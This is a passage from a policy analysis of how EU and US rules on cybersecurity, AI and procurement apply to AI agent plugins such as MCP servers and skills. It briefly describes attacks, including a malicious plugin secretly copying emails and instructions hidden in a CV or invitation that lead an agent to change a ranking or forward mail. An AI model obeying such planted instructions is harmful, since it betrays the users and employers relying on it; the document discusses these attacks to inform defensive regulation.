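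- document the plugin's components, including in an SBOM, which it need not publish;
- deal with vulnerabilities without delay, in proportion to the risk;
- keep testing the plugin;
- supply security updates free of charge, with a message that tells users what they need to do;
- run a contact point and a policy for people who report flaws.

This duty does not require the company to patch every flaw. For example, if a library contains a flaw in a function the plugin never calls, the company may be able to record the flaw and remove the library in its next regular release.

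These duties last for a support period of at least five years, unless people are likely to use the plugin for less time. A plugin seller might argue for a shorter period because agents change so quickly, but it has to document its reasons. Over five years, the €20 price comes to €4 a year per buyer, which also has to cover the company's other expenses. The seller can limit fixes to the latest version if users can upgrade at no cost.

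Finally, the company compiles a technical file, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE marking on the declaration or on the plugin's website. Buyers could easily misread the marking, which is closer to an attestation than to a certificate. The European Commission describes it as a "simple visual self-declaration", so on this plugin it would mean only that the seller claims to comply.

Because the company is in Canada, it also needs someone in the EU, such as an importer or an authorised representative, to deal with the authorities. This person confirms that the declaration and the technical file exist but does not check the code.

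Two exceptions could matter to plugin developers. First, they can release unfinished versions that do not comply, but only for as long as testing requires and with a visible warning, so they can't avoid the Act by keeping a plugin in "beta" for years. Second, a developer who builds an MCP server for one business customer can agree with that customer to drop the requirements for secure default settings and free security updates. Minor customisation of a standard plugin does not qualify.

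### Automatic updates and pinning

Annex I favours automatic security updates, switched on by default, for products whose users would expect them. This conflicts with pinning. If a plugin's author turns malicious, as with postmark-mcp, automatic updates deliver the harmful version to everyone at once.

The Act requires manufacturers to give users an easy way to switch off automatic updates, and it does not require automatic updates in products for professional networks where users would not expect them. An employer can therefore pin its plugins and review each update before installing it. Manufacturers must also supply security fixes separately from new features where that is technically feasible, which makes the fixes quicker to review. They may keep old versions in a public archive, with a warning about the risks, so a user can return to a version from before a bad update.

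### When an agent maker bundles the plugin

An agent maker that ships the calendar plugin as part of its own agent is responsible for the combined product. Article 13(5) requires the maker to exercise due diligence so that third-party components do not compromise that product. This duty also applies to free open-source components that the Act does not otherwise cover.

The depth of the check depends on the risk. Recital 34 suggests looking for the CE marking, reading the component's update history, searching vulnerability databases and running additional security tests. The European Commission adds options such as reviewing the SBOM, isolating risky components and assessing the supplier's security. An agent maker needs to take one or more of these steps. It can use a component without a CE marking.

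The simpler checks would not have caught postmark-mcp, which had a clean update history and entered OSV's database only after Koi had exposed it. To catch it, an agent maker would have had to send test emails through the new version and check who received them. A market surveillance authority could reasonably expect this test for a plugin that handles a whole mailbox, but neither the recital nor the FAQs specifically require it.

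After choosing a plugin, the agent maker must handle vulnerabilities in every bundled component throughout the agent's own support period. If the plugin's author has stopped maintaining it, the agent maker has to write a patch, replace the plugin or disable the affected function. It must also report vulnerabilities to whoever maintains the plugin and share any fixes it develops. This could help volunteers who maintain popular MCP servers, because companies that bundle those servers would have to contribute some of the security work.

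### When the user adds the plugin later

An agent maker has no due diligence duty over a plugin that users find and install on their own. But it still has to assess the risks of its own product, including those from foreseeable use. A company that advertises a plugin directory expects its users to install plugins, so its risk assessment should cover malicious ones.

The agent maker would then be responsible for how the agent handles plugins, though not for the plugins' own code. An authority could ask, for instance, why an agent runs plugins without a sandbox when the Act requires secure default settings. Authorities cannot test this argument until the main duties apply in December 2027.

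The Act is clearer about flaws in the agent itself, such as Plugin4Shell, which Anthropic fixed without mentioning it in its release notes. Once Annex I applies to an agent, its maker will have to send users an advisory message with such a fix. The maker also could not use plans to retire a product as a reason to leave a serious flaw unfixed during the product's support period.

### Who carries out the assessment

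The Act sorts products into classes, and a product's class determines whether its maker needs an outside assessor:

| Class | Who assesses |
|---|---|
| Default (any product not on the Act's lists) | The maker |
| Important, class I | The maker, if it applies a harmonised standard; otherwise a notified body |
| Important, class II | A notified body |
| Critical | A notified body, unless the EU makes a European cybersecurity certificate compulsory |
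| Important, but free and open source | The maker, if it publishes the technical file |

A notified body can assess compliance in two ways, both of which cost the maker more than self-assessment. In the first, it examines one product's design and documentation, tests a sample and issues a time-limited certificate, then periodically audits how the maker handles vulnerabilities. In the second, it assesses the maker's whole quality system, which can cover many products. The European Commission recommends that makers with many products or frequent updates consider the second route, which would suit an agent maker that publishes dozens of its own plugins.

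A product's class depends on its "core functionality", meaning the main features it needs to fulfil its purpose. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, each product has only one core functionality, which the maker names in its technical file. Makers therefore have a reason to describe their products in a way that avoids the stricter classes. However, Orrick reports that promotional materials also count, so an authority can compare the file with the advertising.

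### Whether any listed category fits

The lists do not mention agents or plugins by name. The closest-sounding category is "smart home general purpose virtual assistants", in class I. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025) describes these as internet-connected products that process requests in natural language and, in response, either give the user access to other services or "control the functions of connected devices in residential settings".

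The words "in residential settings" could qualify only the connected devices or all of that description. On the first reading, almost any agent that can open a mailbox on request is a virtual assistant, including one that a company buys for its staff. On the second, the category covers only household products. The second reading is more likely because the category's name begins with "smart home". A home agent that orders groceries and turns off the lights would then probably be in class I, while a coding agent for companies would be in the default class.

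Few plugins could be virtual assistants on either reading, since it is normally the agent that interprets the user's request. But some plugins and related tools fit other categories:

| Product, installed locally | Likely class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar or email plugin | Default | No matching category |
| Plugin that stores passwords | Important, class I | The category for password managers includes browser extensions |
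| Plugin that centrally controls door locks and alarms | Important, class I | The category for home security products includes software that controls them |
| Browser with a built-in agent | Important, class I | The browser category names it explicitly |
| Agent that uses a browser as one component | Default | A component does not determine the class of the whole product |
| Scanner that finds malicious skills on a user's computer | Probably important, class I | The category for antivirus software |

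Under the last row, a tool for vetting plugins may need a stricter assessment than the plugins it vets, which is defensible because many users rely on a scanner's results. The first row is harder to defend, because it lets the maker of a plugin that can read and send all of someone's email assess it alone. Such a plugin arguably fits the reasoning of Recital 43, which says that a product can be important if exploiting its flaws could do severe harm, for example because its central function is processing personal data.

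The lists can change, and under Recital 49 the Commission should consult manufacturers when it considers an update. Adding agents to class I would make more sense than adding plugins, because there are far fewer agents and each one verifies and confines every plugin it runs. A notified body's fee could also exceed everything a €20 plugin earns.

An EU country can't close this gap alone, because under Recital 13 member states may not add security conditions for selling products that the Act covers. They can still set stricter rules for products used by essential services such as energy suppliers, and any employer or public body can set stricter requirements for the plugins it buys.

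### When an update needs a new assessment

A "substantial modification" turns an existing product into a new one in the eyes of the law, so the manufacturer has to assess its conformity again. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, the July guidance bases the test on the change in risk, not on the size of the change. Applied to the calendar plugin, Recital 39 suggests these results:

| Update | Substantial modification? |
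|---|---|
| Fixes a flaw in how the plugin stores login tokens | No: it lowers the risk and keeps the same purpose |
| Adds Portuguese menus | Generally not |
| Lets the agent read files attached to invitations | Probably, unless the original risk assessment allowed for it |
| Sends a hidden copy of each invitation to the seller | Yes: it increases the risk |

This test would catch a change like the one in postmark-mcp, but the seller applies it, and a malicious seller won't declare the change. Even an honest seller of a default product only repeats the self-assessment, which nobody else sees unless an authority asks for the file. If a notified body certified the product, it must examine the modified version.

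The phrase "unless the original risk assessment allowed for it" also gives sellers some freedom. A company that plans to add attachments next year can cover them in its first assessment and avoid a second one. That is reasonable if the company analyses the risk in advance, but less so if it just lists every feature it might want.

Changing the agent's model is harder to classify. It could be a substantial modification of the agent if it increases the risk in a way the agent's maker had not assessed. The plugins' makers would probably not need to reassess their products, since they have changed nothing, even though their earlier tests may no longer be valid.

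The same concept determines how the Act treats older plugins. The main duties apply to a product first sold before 11 December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. For physical goods, each unit counts separately, so a manufacturer can't keep producing an old, non-compliant router. For software, however, Orrick explains that later downloads of the same version do not count as new placements on the market. The Toronto company could therefore release its plugin in November 2027 and keep selling it for years without meeting the main duties, as long as it made only minor updates.

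According to the Cybersecurity Coalition (2026), an industry group, the final guidance requires a manufacturer that adds a risky feature to an old product to bring only the modified part up to standard. In an example from the Commission's earlier FAQs, the maker of an old smart television would have had to make the television compliant after a substantial modification. The change lets manufacturers improve old products without rebuilding them, but it also leaves more old code outside the Act.

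### Reporting attacks

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, including those affecting products sold before the Act's main duties apply. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix or other corrective measure becoming available, and the final report on an incident is due within a month.

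Manufacturers submit each report once, through a platform run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The report goes to the national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) in the country of the manufacturer's main establishment, and normally to ENISA at the same time. That CSIRT passes it on to the CSIRTs of other countries where the product is available, but can delay this if sharing it early would be dangerous. Manufacturers must also inform affected users. If they are slow to do so, the CSIRTs can warn users themselves.

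A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it. AIR's discovery of Plugin4Shell would not have qualified on its own, because good-faith research is exempt. Severe incidents include an attacker inserting malicious code into the channel a manufacturer uses to send out security updates. A company that sells plugins would have to report an attack like the one on TanStack if the attack affected the company's own releases.

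If attackers are exploiting a bundled plugin's flaw in an agent, the agent maker must report it. The plugin's maker must also report it if it placed the plugin on the market as a separate product. An agent maker does not have to report the flaw if its product contains it but can't be attacked through it.

These rules do not work well for a plugin that is malicious by design. Its developer won't report it, and the agent maker may have nothing to report either, because the plugin may only use access the user granted rather than exploit a flaw in the agent. Anyone can voluntarily notify a response team, including security firms such as Koi and Zenity. An agent maker that discovers a malicious plugin should do so too, since the warning could then reach users of other agents.

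### Enforcement after the sale

National market surveillance authorities enforce the Act. They can demand a manufacturer's technical file, test a product themselves and require the manufacturer to correct or withdraw it. The Act also provides for fines. Response teams pass the reports they receive to these authorities, which helps the authorities decide which products to investigate.

This system works best against a company that authorities can identify and locate, and that has something to lose. ClawHavoc's attackers uploaded their skills through new accounts, so an authority would have struggled to find anyone to fine. Authorities also mostly act after a product is on sale. ClawHub alone gained hundreds of skills a day last spring, far more than any authority could test.

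Importers and distributors provide another check on physical goods. EU product law generally requires them to confirm that a product has its CE marking and the right documents before they pass it on. Many plugins reach users directly from the author or through a marketplace, so whether anyone has to make this check may depend on whether the marketplace counts as a distributor.

Under Recital 78 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a marketplace's role depends on what it does for each product. If it only brings buyers and sellers together, it is not a distributor and has no specific duties under the Act. If it also distributes a plugin, it is a distributor for that plugin. If it sells a plugin under its own brand, it is the manufacturer.

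A marketplace that lists a plugin and sends users to the author's GitHub page therefore has a strong argument that it is only an intermediary. One that buys licences and resells them is a distributor. Cases in between are harder to classify, such as a marketplace that stores a paid plugin, takes the money and delivers the file. In practice it supplies the product, but many app stores do the same and would argue that the developer is the seller. The recital calls for assessing each case individually. A free, non-commercial plugin creates no distributor duties in any of these arrangements, because the Act does not treat it as a product on the market.

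The recital says only that pure intermediaries should "strive to cooperate" with authorities. That is weak, given how quickly a marketplace can remove a malicious plugin. The Act would protect plugin users better if it required every marketplace, whether or not it counts as a distributor, to promptly remove any product that an authority identifies as dangerous.

Stewards have lighter duties, which focus on the security and continued viability of the software they support. A foundation that looks after an MCP server does not have to put a CE marking on it or guarantee five years of updates. Companies that bundle the server must still do their own due diligence.

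### Standards and attestation for open source

Annex I describes results, such as secure default settings, without specifying how to achieve them. Harmonised standards are meant to supply that detail. The Commission asked Europe's standards organisations for 41 standards, 15 general and 26 for particular types of product. The organisations are combining the general ones into three documents.

Work on the standards is running late. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, a draft amendment in July 2026 moved the deadline for the general standards on secure development and vulnerability handling from 30 August to 31 October 2026, and the deadline for the product standards from 30 October to 31 December. The general standard on the security properties of products is due on 30 October 2027, six weeks before the main duties apply. After the organisations adopt a standard, the Commission must assess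 it and cite it in the EU's Official Journal before manufacturers gain a presumption of conformity.

The delay affects plugins and agents differently. The product standards cover only the listed categories, so a calendar plugin will have to rely on the general standards. Its seller can assess the plugin itself with or without a standard, but will have to design it before knowing exactly what the last general standard requires. The delay matters more to the maker of a browser with a built-in agent, because without a harmonised standard a notified body has to assess the browser.

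For open-source components, the Act lets the Commission set up voluntary security attestation programmes. An agent maker could use such an attestation as part of its due diligence. Attestation would suit popular MCP servers that volunteers maintain, because one good assessment could replace dozens of superficial ones by the companies that bundle the server. In its FAQs, the Commission mentions the power but names no programme that uses it. Someone would have to pay for the assessments, and the companies that save on their own checks are better able to do so than the volunteers. Each attestation would also have to apply to an exact version of the component.

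### Compensation for users

The Act makes manufacturers answerable to authorities, while a separate law, the new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), covers compensation. Under the directive, a manufacturer is liable for damage caused by a defect in its product even if it was not negligent. Courts consider whether the product was as safe as people could expect, taking cybersecurity requirements into account. A plugin seller's failure to meet Annex I of the Act could therefore help an injured user's case.

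According to the European Commission, the directive also holds a manufacturer liable for defects that it introduces through an update after the sale, or that arise because it failed to supply one. If the Toronto company's update made the plugin delete a customer's family photos, the company could not defend itself by pointing out that the original version was safe. If an agent maker had bundled the plugin, the customer could probably claim against the agent maker, which is the manufacturer of the combined product and likely to have more money.

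The user must still show that the directive compensates the kind of loss they suffered. This is likely to be easier for deleted files than for leaked email, which is the more typical harm from a malicious plugin. Claims over a text-only skill are harder because the directive does not treat information as a product. A right to compensation is also of little use if nobody can identify the author.

### Whether the Act asks too much

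A critic could say that the Act overreaches. To sell a €20 plugin, the Toronto company has to write a risk assessment, keep a technical file, find a representative in the EU and supply security updates for years. A hobbyist can give away a similar plugin with none of these duties. The company may leave the EU market or move the whole plugin to a remote server, which would generally take it outside the Act, but neither change would make users safer.

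The European Commission answers that the duties depend on risk and that it is helping small companies meet them. When it published the July guidance, it called it "simplification in action" and pointed to its practical examples, flowcharts and attention to small businesses. Legislators also argued, in Recital 4, that one set of rules for the whole EU is easier to follow than differing national rules. Both points have some force, particularly for a company that sells in several countries, but companies must still meet the duties that the examples explain.

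Industry's reaction to the guidance was fairly positive. The Cybersecurity Coalition welcomed it, partly because the Commission had clarified that minor updates do not automatically restart the five-year support period. It listed three problems that remain:

- Cloud services that form part of a product may have to meet both the Act and the NIS 2 Directive. This could affect a medium-sized company whose plugin depends on its own server.
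- An organisation that gives an open-source project only incidental help could still count as its steward. A company that occasionally helps to maintain a free MCP server may want to know where the line is.
- It is unclear when manufacturers can reuse risk assessments and documents across similar products.

The last problem matters most to small plugin sellers. A company with twenty plugins, each for a different calendar, would save much work if one assessment could cover most of them. Orrick reads the guidance as allowing this when the differences between the plugins do not affect security. But two calendars may handle logins differently, and the seller has to judge whether that difference affects security.

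The criticism is fair about the paperwork but not about the duties to fix flaws and warn users, which address failures already seen among agent makers. The Commission could reduce the paperwork without weakening those duties by publishing model risk assessments for common kinds of plugin. The seller of a plugin that only reformats text could then fill in a page or two, while the seller of one that reads email would have to explain in detail how it protects the mailbox.

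## The EU AI Act and European cybersecurity certificates

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, regulates AI systems according to their purpose and has no rules specifically for plugins. Most of its duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems used in eight areas, such as education, employment and law enforcement, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. A company that sells a high-risk system is responsible for everything inside it, including third-party plugins, so the Act affects plugin authors indirectly.

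Under the Act, the provider is the company that sells the system under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. For a recruitment agent, these are normally the agent maker and the employer.

### The written agreement with suppliers

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each third party whose tools, services or components it uses. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The current text is in the European Commission's *Article 25*.

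The wording of Article 25(4) is broader than the Cyber Resilience Act's definition of a product. A remote MCP server is a service, and a skill written entirely in English can be a tool or component whether or not it counts as computer code. Both kinds of plugin may fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act, but Article 25(4) probably covers them when they are part of a high-risk system.

In July 2026 the "Digital Omnibus on AI", the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the AI Act. It added AI models to the list of supplies that need an agreement and made breaches of Article 25(4) punishable by fines on "providers and operators". The Act's definition of an operator includes deployers, importers and distributors, but not companies that only supply components. The author of a plugin that contains no AI could therefore argue that only the agent maker can be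 fined for a missing agreement.

Suppliers that offer tools or components to the public under a free and open-source licence don't need an agreement. The European Commission's *Recital 89* encourages them to publish standard documentation instead, such as model cards and data sheets. The exemption doesn't cover general-purpose AI models, and it may not cover a company that publishes its server's code but sells access to a copy it runs itself, since the customer is buying a service.

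### A recruitment agent with a CV-parsing plugin

Suppose an agent maker sells an agent that reads job applications, ranks the applicants and invites the best ones to an interview. It uses another company's MCP server to turn each CV into a table of jobs, dates and qualifications. The agent is high-risk because it helps decide who gets a job.

If the parser loses the dates from CVs with two columns, an experienced applicant could look like a beginner and drop down the ranking, even though the parser's author might say that the plugin only copies text into a table. The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems address products in which several components jointly influence a decision. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes this as one of the guidelines' more practically relevant clarifications. The agent maker needs an agreement with the parser's author, however the parser itself is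 classified.

Much of what the agent maker needs follows from Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure. They must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their behaviour or results by exploiting vulnerabilities. For example, an applicant could use white text to hide an instruction in a CV for the agent to rank the CV first, and the parser might pass this text on to the model.

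The parser's developer could also turn malicious, as postmark-mcp's developer did. The parser's developer could argue that it was not an "unauthorised" third party, because the agent maker had chosen its plugin. This argument is weak, because permission to parse CVs does not include permission to copy them or alter the ranking.

The Act leaves the details of the agreement to the two companies. In this case, the agent maker should ask the author for:

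- error rates for the languages and layouts that applicants use, with any known failures;
- a list of the places where the plugin sends or stores CVs;
- access to each new version for testing before employers receive it;
- prompt warning of security problems, and help with investigating them.

The third item matters most for a remote server, because its author would have to run the new version separately until the agent maker had tested it.

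The employer gets instructions for use from the agent maker and has to follow them, have people oversee the agent, and monitor how it works. It does not need its own agreement with the parser's author. If the parser is open source, its author has no obligations to the agent maker under Article 25(4), but the agent maker still has to meet Article 15 and must do more of the testing itself.

A written agreement doesn't show that a plugin is secure, because the two companies can sign it without anyone inspecting the plugin, and a malicious author could make false promises. Negotiating could also be hard for an agent maker with hundreds of suppliers or a plugin author with no lawyer. The European Commission's AI Office may publish free model terms for these agreements. Terms written for plugins, with a standard clause on new versions, would help small authors most.

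### When the employer adds the plugin after purchase

An employer that installs a plugin itself may take over the provider's duties. Under Article 25(1), this happens if the employer makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system or gives another system a new purpose that makes that system high-risk. The AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose.

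Applied to the recruitment example, the likely results are:

| What the employer does | Provider afterwards | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Installs a parser that the agent maker assessed and lists as supported | Agent maker | The original assessment allowed for the change |
| Installs an unassessed parser that affects the ranking | Probably the employer | Substantial modification of a high-risk system |
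| Adds a parser to a general office agent and tells it to rank applicants | Employer | New, high-risk purpose |
| Adds a plugin that only books interviews | Probably the agent maker | The ranking stays the same, unless the plugin weakens the agent's security |

In the second and third cases, the employer has to assess the system's conformity and reach its own agreement with the parser's author. The original agent maker must help by supplying technical documentation, describing known limitations and giving the employer access for testing. It can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Such a statement would protect the maker of the office agent, but probably not the maker of the recruitment agent, because that agent was already high-risk when it was sold.

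These rules are demanding for an installation that takes a minute. A recruiter who installs a better parser is unlikely to know that the company may have become the provider of a high-risk AI system, and the company probably lacks the staff to assess one.

But the rules give agent makers a good reason to vet plugins. Employers will prefer an agent with a list of plugins they can add without taking on the provider's duties, and the agent maker can block the rest by default. The Cyber Resilience Act creates a weaker incentive because it requires no due diligence from agent makers on plugins that users find themselves. However, as with marketplaces, an agent maker could favour its own plugins, and a small author left off the list would struggle to sell to employers.

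### Application dates and guidelines

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment agents;
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they are covered by EU product safety laws, such as safety components in certain products.

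Articles 15 and 25 apply from these dates. For the recruitment agent, that is nine days before the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act start to apply.

A system already on the market by the date the high-risk rules start to apply to it is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An agent maker could therefore launch its recruitment agent in November 2027 and keep selling the same design. The maker would probably keep this exemption if it replaced the parser with one that reads more file types, but would probably lose it if the new parser also scored applicants.

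On 19 May 2026, the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, and the consultation closed on 23 June. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Act Update* that the guidelines are not strictly binding but will influence regulators. In *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) point out that the draft covers only classification and that guidance on compliance was still to come.

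The missing guidance matters more for plugins. The European Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* set out plans for separate guidelines during 2026 on the high-risk requirements, responsibilities along the value chain and substantial modification. The Omnibus also requires guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, but sets no deadline for them. They could settle whether a marketplace's standard terms count as a written agreement, and when a new plugin amounts to a substantial modification. Agent makers need both answers well before December 2027 to have time to renegotiate with their suppliers.

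### Who assesses a system under both Acts

A recruitment agent that employers install on their own computers falls under both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. In Article 12 of the latter, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union provided a way to avoid proving the same thing twice. The agent counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if:

1. it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements for products;
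2. its maker's processes meet the requirements for handling vulnerabilities;
3. its declaration of conformity shows the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

The Omnibus repeated this rule in the AI Act to make it easier to find. The rule does not cover accuracy or robustness, so a parser that is secure but misreads foreign qualifications can still put the agent in breach of Article 15.

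When a high-risk AI system is also covered by the Cyber Resilience Act, the AI Act's assessment procedure normally applies. Of the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act, only biometric systems can currently require a notified body (an outside assessor), so the makers of a recruitment agent assess it themselves. However, if the Cyber Resilience Act requires an outside assessor for the product, that assessor must still check its cybersecurity, even if the AI Act allows self-assessment.

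| Form of the recruitment agent | Who assesses cybersecurity | Who assesses the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Online service with nothing to install | Its maker, directly under Article 15 | Its maker |
| Installed program in the default class | Its maker, who can use the declaration for both Acts | Its maker |
| Feature of a browser whose maker has not fully applied a harmonised standard | A notified body | The browser's maker |

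The amended AI Act mentions agents in one place. Notified bodies must specify which technologies they are competent to assess, and the new list of codes includes one for emerging technologies, "including Agentic AI". This could help build expertise in assessing agents, but it does not require outside assessment for any more agents.

The Omnibus also affects who enforces the AI Act after the sale. If a company builds its recruitment agent on its own general-purpose model, only the AI Office can enforce the Act against it as a provider. A national authority normally supervises a company that builds a similar agent on someone else's model, or an employer that becomes a provider by adding a plugin. Two agents that use the same parser could therefore have different supervisors, both of which might contact the parser's author.

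### How European cybersecurity certification works

Buyers who want an independent assessment can ask for a certificate. The EU's Cybersecurity Act, Regulation 2019/881, created a voluntary framework for certifying products, services and processes, as the certification company Nemko explains in *EU Cybersecurity Act 2026*. ENISA drafts certification schemes at the European Commission's request, and the Commission adopts them as law. Accredited laboratories then test products, and certification bodies decide whether to issue certificates.

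The EU Cybersecurity Act sets three levels of assurance, which differ mainly in the attacker the product should withstand. "Basic" covers known, simple risks, and a scheme may let makers assess their own products at this level. "Substantial" also covers attackers with limited skills and resources. "High" covers state-of-the-art attacks by attackers with significant skills and resources.

EUCC, the first scheme under the Act, builds on Common Criteria, an international standard that governments and companies have long used to evaluate products such as smart cards. EUCC offers only the "substantial" and "high" levels and does not allow self-assessment. At the "high" level, a national authority either issues the certificate or authorises a certification body to do so. The maker pays for the evaluation.

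The maker first writes a document called a security target, which states what the product protects, against which threats and how. The laboratory examines the design, tests the product and looks for weaknesses that an attacker of the chosen level could exploit. The certificate covers only what is in the security target. If the target for a calendar plugin covered how it stores login tokens but not who receives its emails, the plugin could be certified and still send hidden copies of those emails to its author.

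The certificate applies to the version the laboratory evaluated. When the maker changes the product, it describes the change and its effect on security to the certification body. If the effect is minor, the body can extend the certificate to the new version without a full evaluation. If it is major, the laboratory has to evaluate the product again, although it can reuse results that still hold.

EUCC also has a faster route for patches. If a manufacturer has its patching process evaluated along with the product, it can release a fix for a critical vulnerability while the laboratory is still assessing the fix.

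### Whether EUCC suits a plugin that changes weekly

These rules handle change better than most current plugin checks. They tie approval to a version, base the assessment of an update on its effect rather than its length, and allow urgent fixes to be released quickly. A certification body also sees the maker's account of each change, whereas under the Cyber Resilience Act most sellers keep it in their own files.

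Frequent releases make plugins hard to certify. If the first evaluation took three months (an invented figure), a plugin with weekly releases would be 13 versions ahead by the time its certificate arrived. If one release in ten then had a major effect on security, the plugin's author would need about five more evaluations a year, and few plugins could earn enough to pay for them. The author could release less often, but users would then wait longer for ordinary improvements.

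Accepting minor changes without close review is also unsafe, because the certification body relies heavily on the maker's description. The developer of postmark-mcp could have described the version that secretly copied emails as a small correction to the mail function.

The scheme would suit some plugins poorly even if they never changed. A skill's certificate would mean little once the agent maker switched models, and users could not tell from a remote server's certificate which version was running.

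EUCC makes more sense for the parts of an agent that protect users from plugins, such as the sandbox, the credential store and the software that compares an installed plugin with its approved version. These parts have a clear security purpose and should change less often than the plugins. One evaluation would also benefit everyone who uses the agent. Certifying the software that checks plugins would have been valuable before Plugin4Shell if the security target had required the agent to verify what it installed.

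A lighter scheme for plugins themselves could certify how an author develops, tests and releases new versions, and add automated checks of each release. The Cybersecurity Act already allows certification of processes. A process certificate would give less assurance about any single version, but it would stay valid after an update. It would suit a company that publishes many plugins better than a hobbyist who publishes one.

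### The proposed revision of the Cybersecurity Act

On 20 January 2026, the Commission proposed a replacement for the Cybersecurity Act, known as the Cybersecurity Act 2, along with new rules on supply chains. The replacement has not become law. In *EU cybersecurity rules* (2026), the industry group DIGITALEUROPE says it wants the new act to make the certification framework "useful", which suggests that companies are not satisfied with the current framework.

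The proposed supply-chain rules concern who controls a supplier more than whether its code is safe. The Commission could designate a foreign country as a cybersecurity concern and classify suppliers controlled from there as high-risk. Those suppliers would lose access to EU funding, standardisation work and public contracts, and companies in critical sectors might have to remove their equipment, according to Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) reports that mobile networks would have up to 36 months to remove such suppliers' components from key assets.

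Member states have since reportedly dropped the power to designate countries, for fear of economic retaliation from China. Kitson (2026), in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*, writes that regulators would instead focus on individual companies and keep the power to ban or remove dangerous equipment. The European Parliament has yet to vote, and the provisional timetable has a committee vote in January 2027 and a plenary vote in March (Tar and Newman, 2026, *EU lawmakers plan early 2027 vote on strengthening cybersecurity framework*).

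If the rules pass in this form, they could affect an energy company whose agents use a plugin from a supplier the EU considers high-risk. They would do little against a lone developer inside the EU, like the creator of postmark-mcp, or against attackers who are hard to identify, like those behind ClawHavoc.

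## US federal purchasing rules for software suppliers

A government can also set security rules by refusing to buy from suppliers that don't meet its conditions. In 2022 the White House told US federal agencies to use software only if its producer had attested to secure development practices. In January 2026 the White House withdrew this requirement and left each agency to set its own. Officials wrote these rules for ordinary software, but an agency that buys an AI agent has to apply them to plugins too.

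### The 2021 order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on 12 May 2021, a few months after the discovery of the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers hid malicious code in updates to network software that many agencies used. Section 4 of the order (Federal Register, 2021) stated that commercial software often lacked transparency and adequate controls against tampering, and instructed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to issue guidance for suppliers on ten subjects, including separate build environments, vulnerability checks before each release, a software bill of materials (SBOM) for every product, and attestation. Suppliers were also to attest, as far as practicable, to the integrity and provenance of open-source software in their products.

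The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agency management, then had to make agencies follow the guidance. The order also called for new purchasing regulations, after which agencies would remove non-compliant products from government-wide contracts. The threat of removal would have given suppliers a strong reason to comply.

The order prioritized "critical software", such as programs that need elevated privileges or direct access to networks and computing resources. An agent that runs commands on an official's computer would fit that description. This focus on access suits plugins better than the Cyber Resilience Act's focus on where a program runs.

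### NIST's framework applied to a plugin

The guidance rests on NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.1*, which sorts its practices into four groups. It describes results and leaves the methods to developers, who can skip practices that don't fit their product. For the author of the earlier calendar plugin, the groups could mean:

| Group | Aim | Example for the plugin's author |
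|---|---|---|
| Prepare the Organization | Have people, processes and tools ready | Write down which addresses the plugin may contact |
| Protect the Software | Prevent tampering and unauthorised access | Limit who can edit the repository, and publish a fingerprint of each release |
| Produce Well-Secured Software | Release software with few vulnerabilities | Test whether an instruction hidden in an invitation can make the agent forward email |
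| Respond to Vulnerabilities | Fix flaws and stop similar ones recurring | After fixing a leaked login token, search the rest of the code for the same mistake |

A hobbyist could do all of this without a security department. Under the framework, companies should also pass their security requirements on to commercial component suppliers, and it suggests requiring those suppliers to attest that they comply. On that basis, an agent maker could demand attestations from the plugin authors it pays.

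These practices help more against careless authors and outside attackers than against malicious authors. The developer of postmark-mcp could have protected the repository, scanned the code and provided a contact point for researchers, and still have added the line that copied every email.

NIST later published a supplement for AI. Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, add practices mainly for companies that develop models, such as protecting model weights and checking training data for signs of poisoning. Other additions matter to agent makers as well:

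- verify the origin and security of AI components from outside, and scan them for malicious content before use;
- log and validate prompts and outputs, and clean or drop those that cause problems;
- test a model again after retraining it or adding data sources;
- be ready to stop using a model or return to an earlier version.

The third recommendation would suit plugins if it also worked in reverse, so that an agent maker retested important plugins whenever it switched models.

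Booth and colleagues warn that AI blurs the boundary between code and data, which is the difficulty with a skill written in English. Their examples of outside AI components are datasets, reward models, adaptation layers and configuration parameters, but they don't mention skills or tool servers. The supplement also excludes the deployment and operation of AI systems, so it offers little help with a plugin added to a working agent.

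The framework is more flexible than EU law about what counts as code. Its practice on code review covers scripts and any other code that an organisation "deems human-readable". An agency could therefore ask suppliers to review a skill's English instructions as if they were code, even if no court has decided whether such instructions are software.

### From the order to the form

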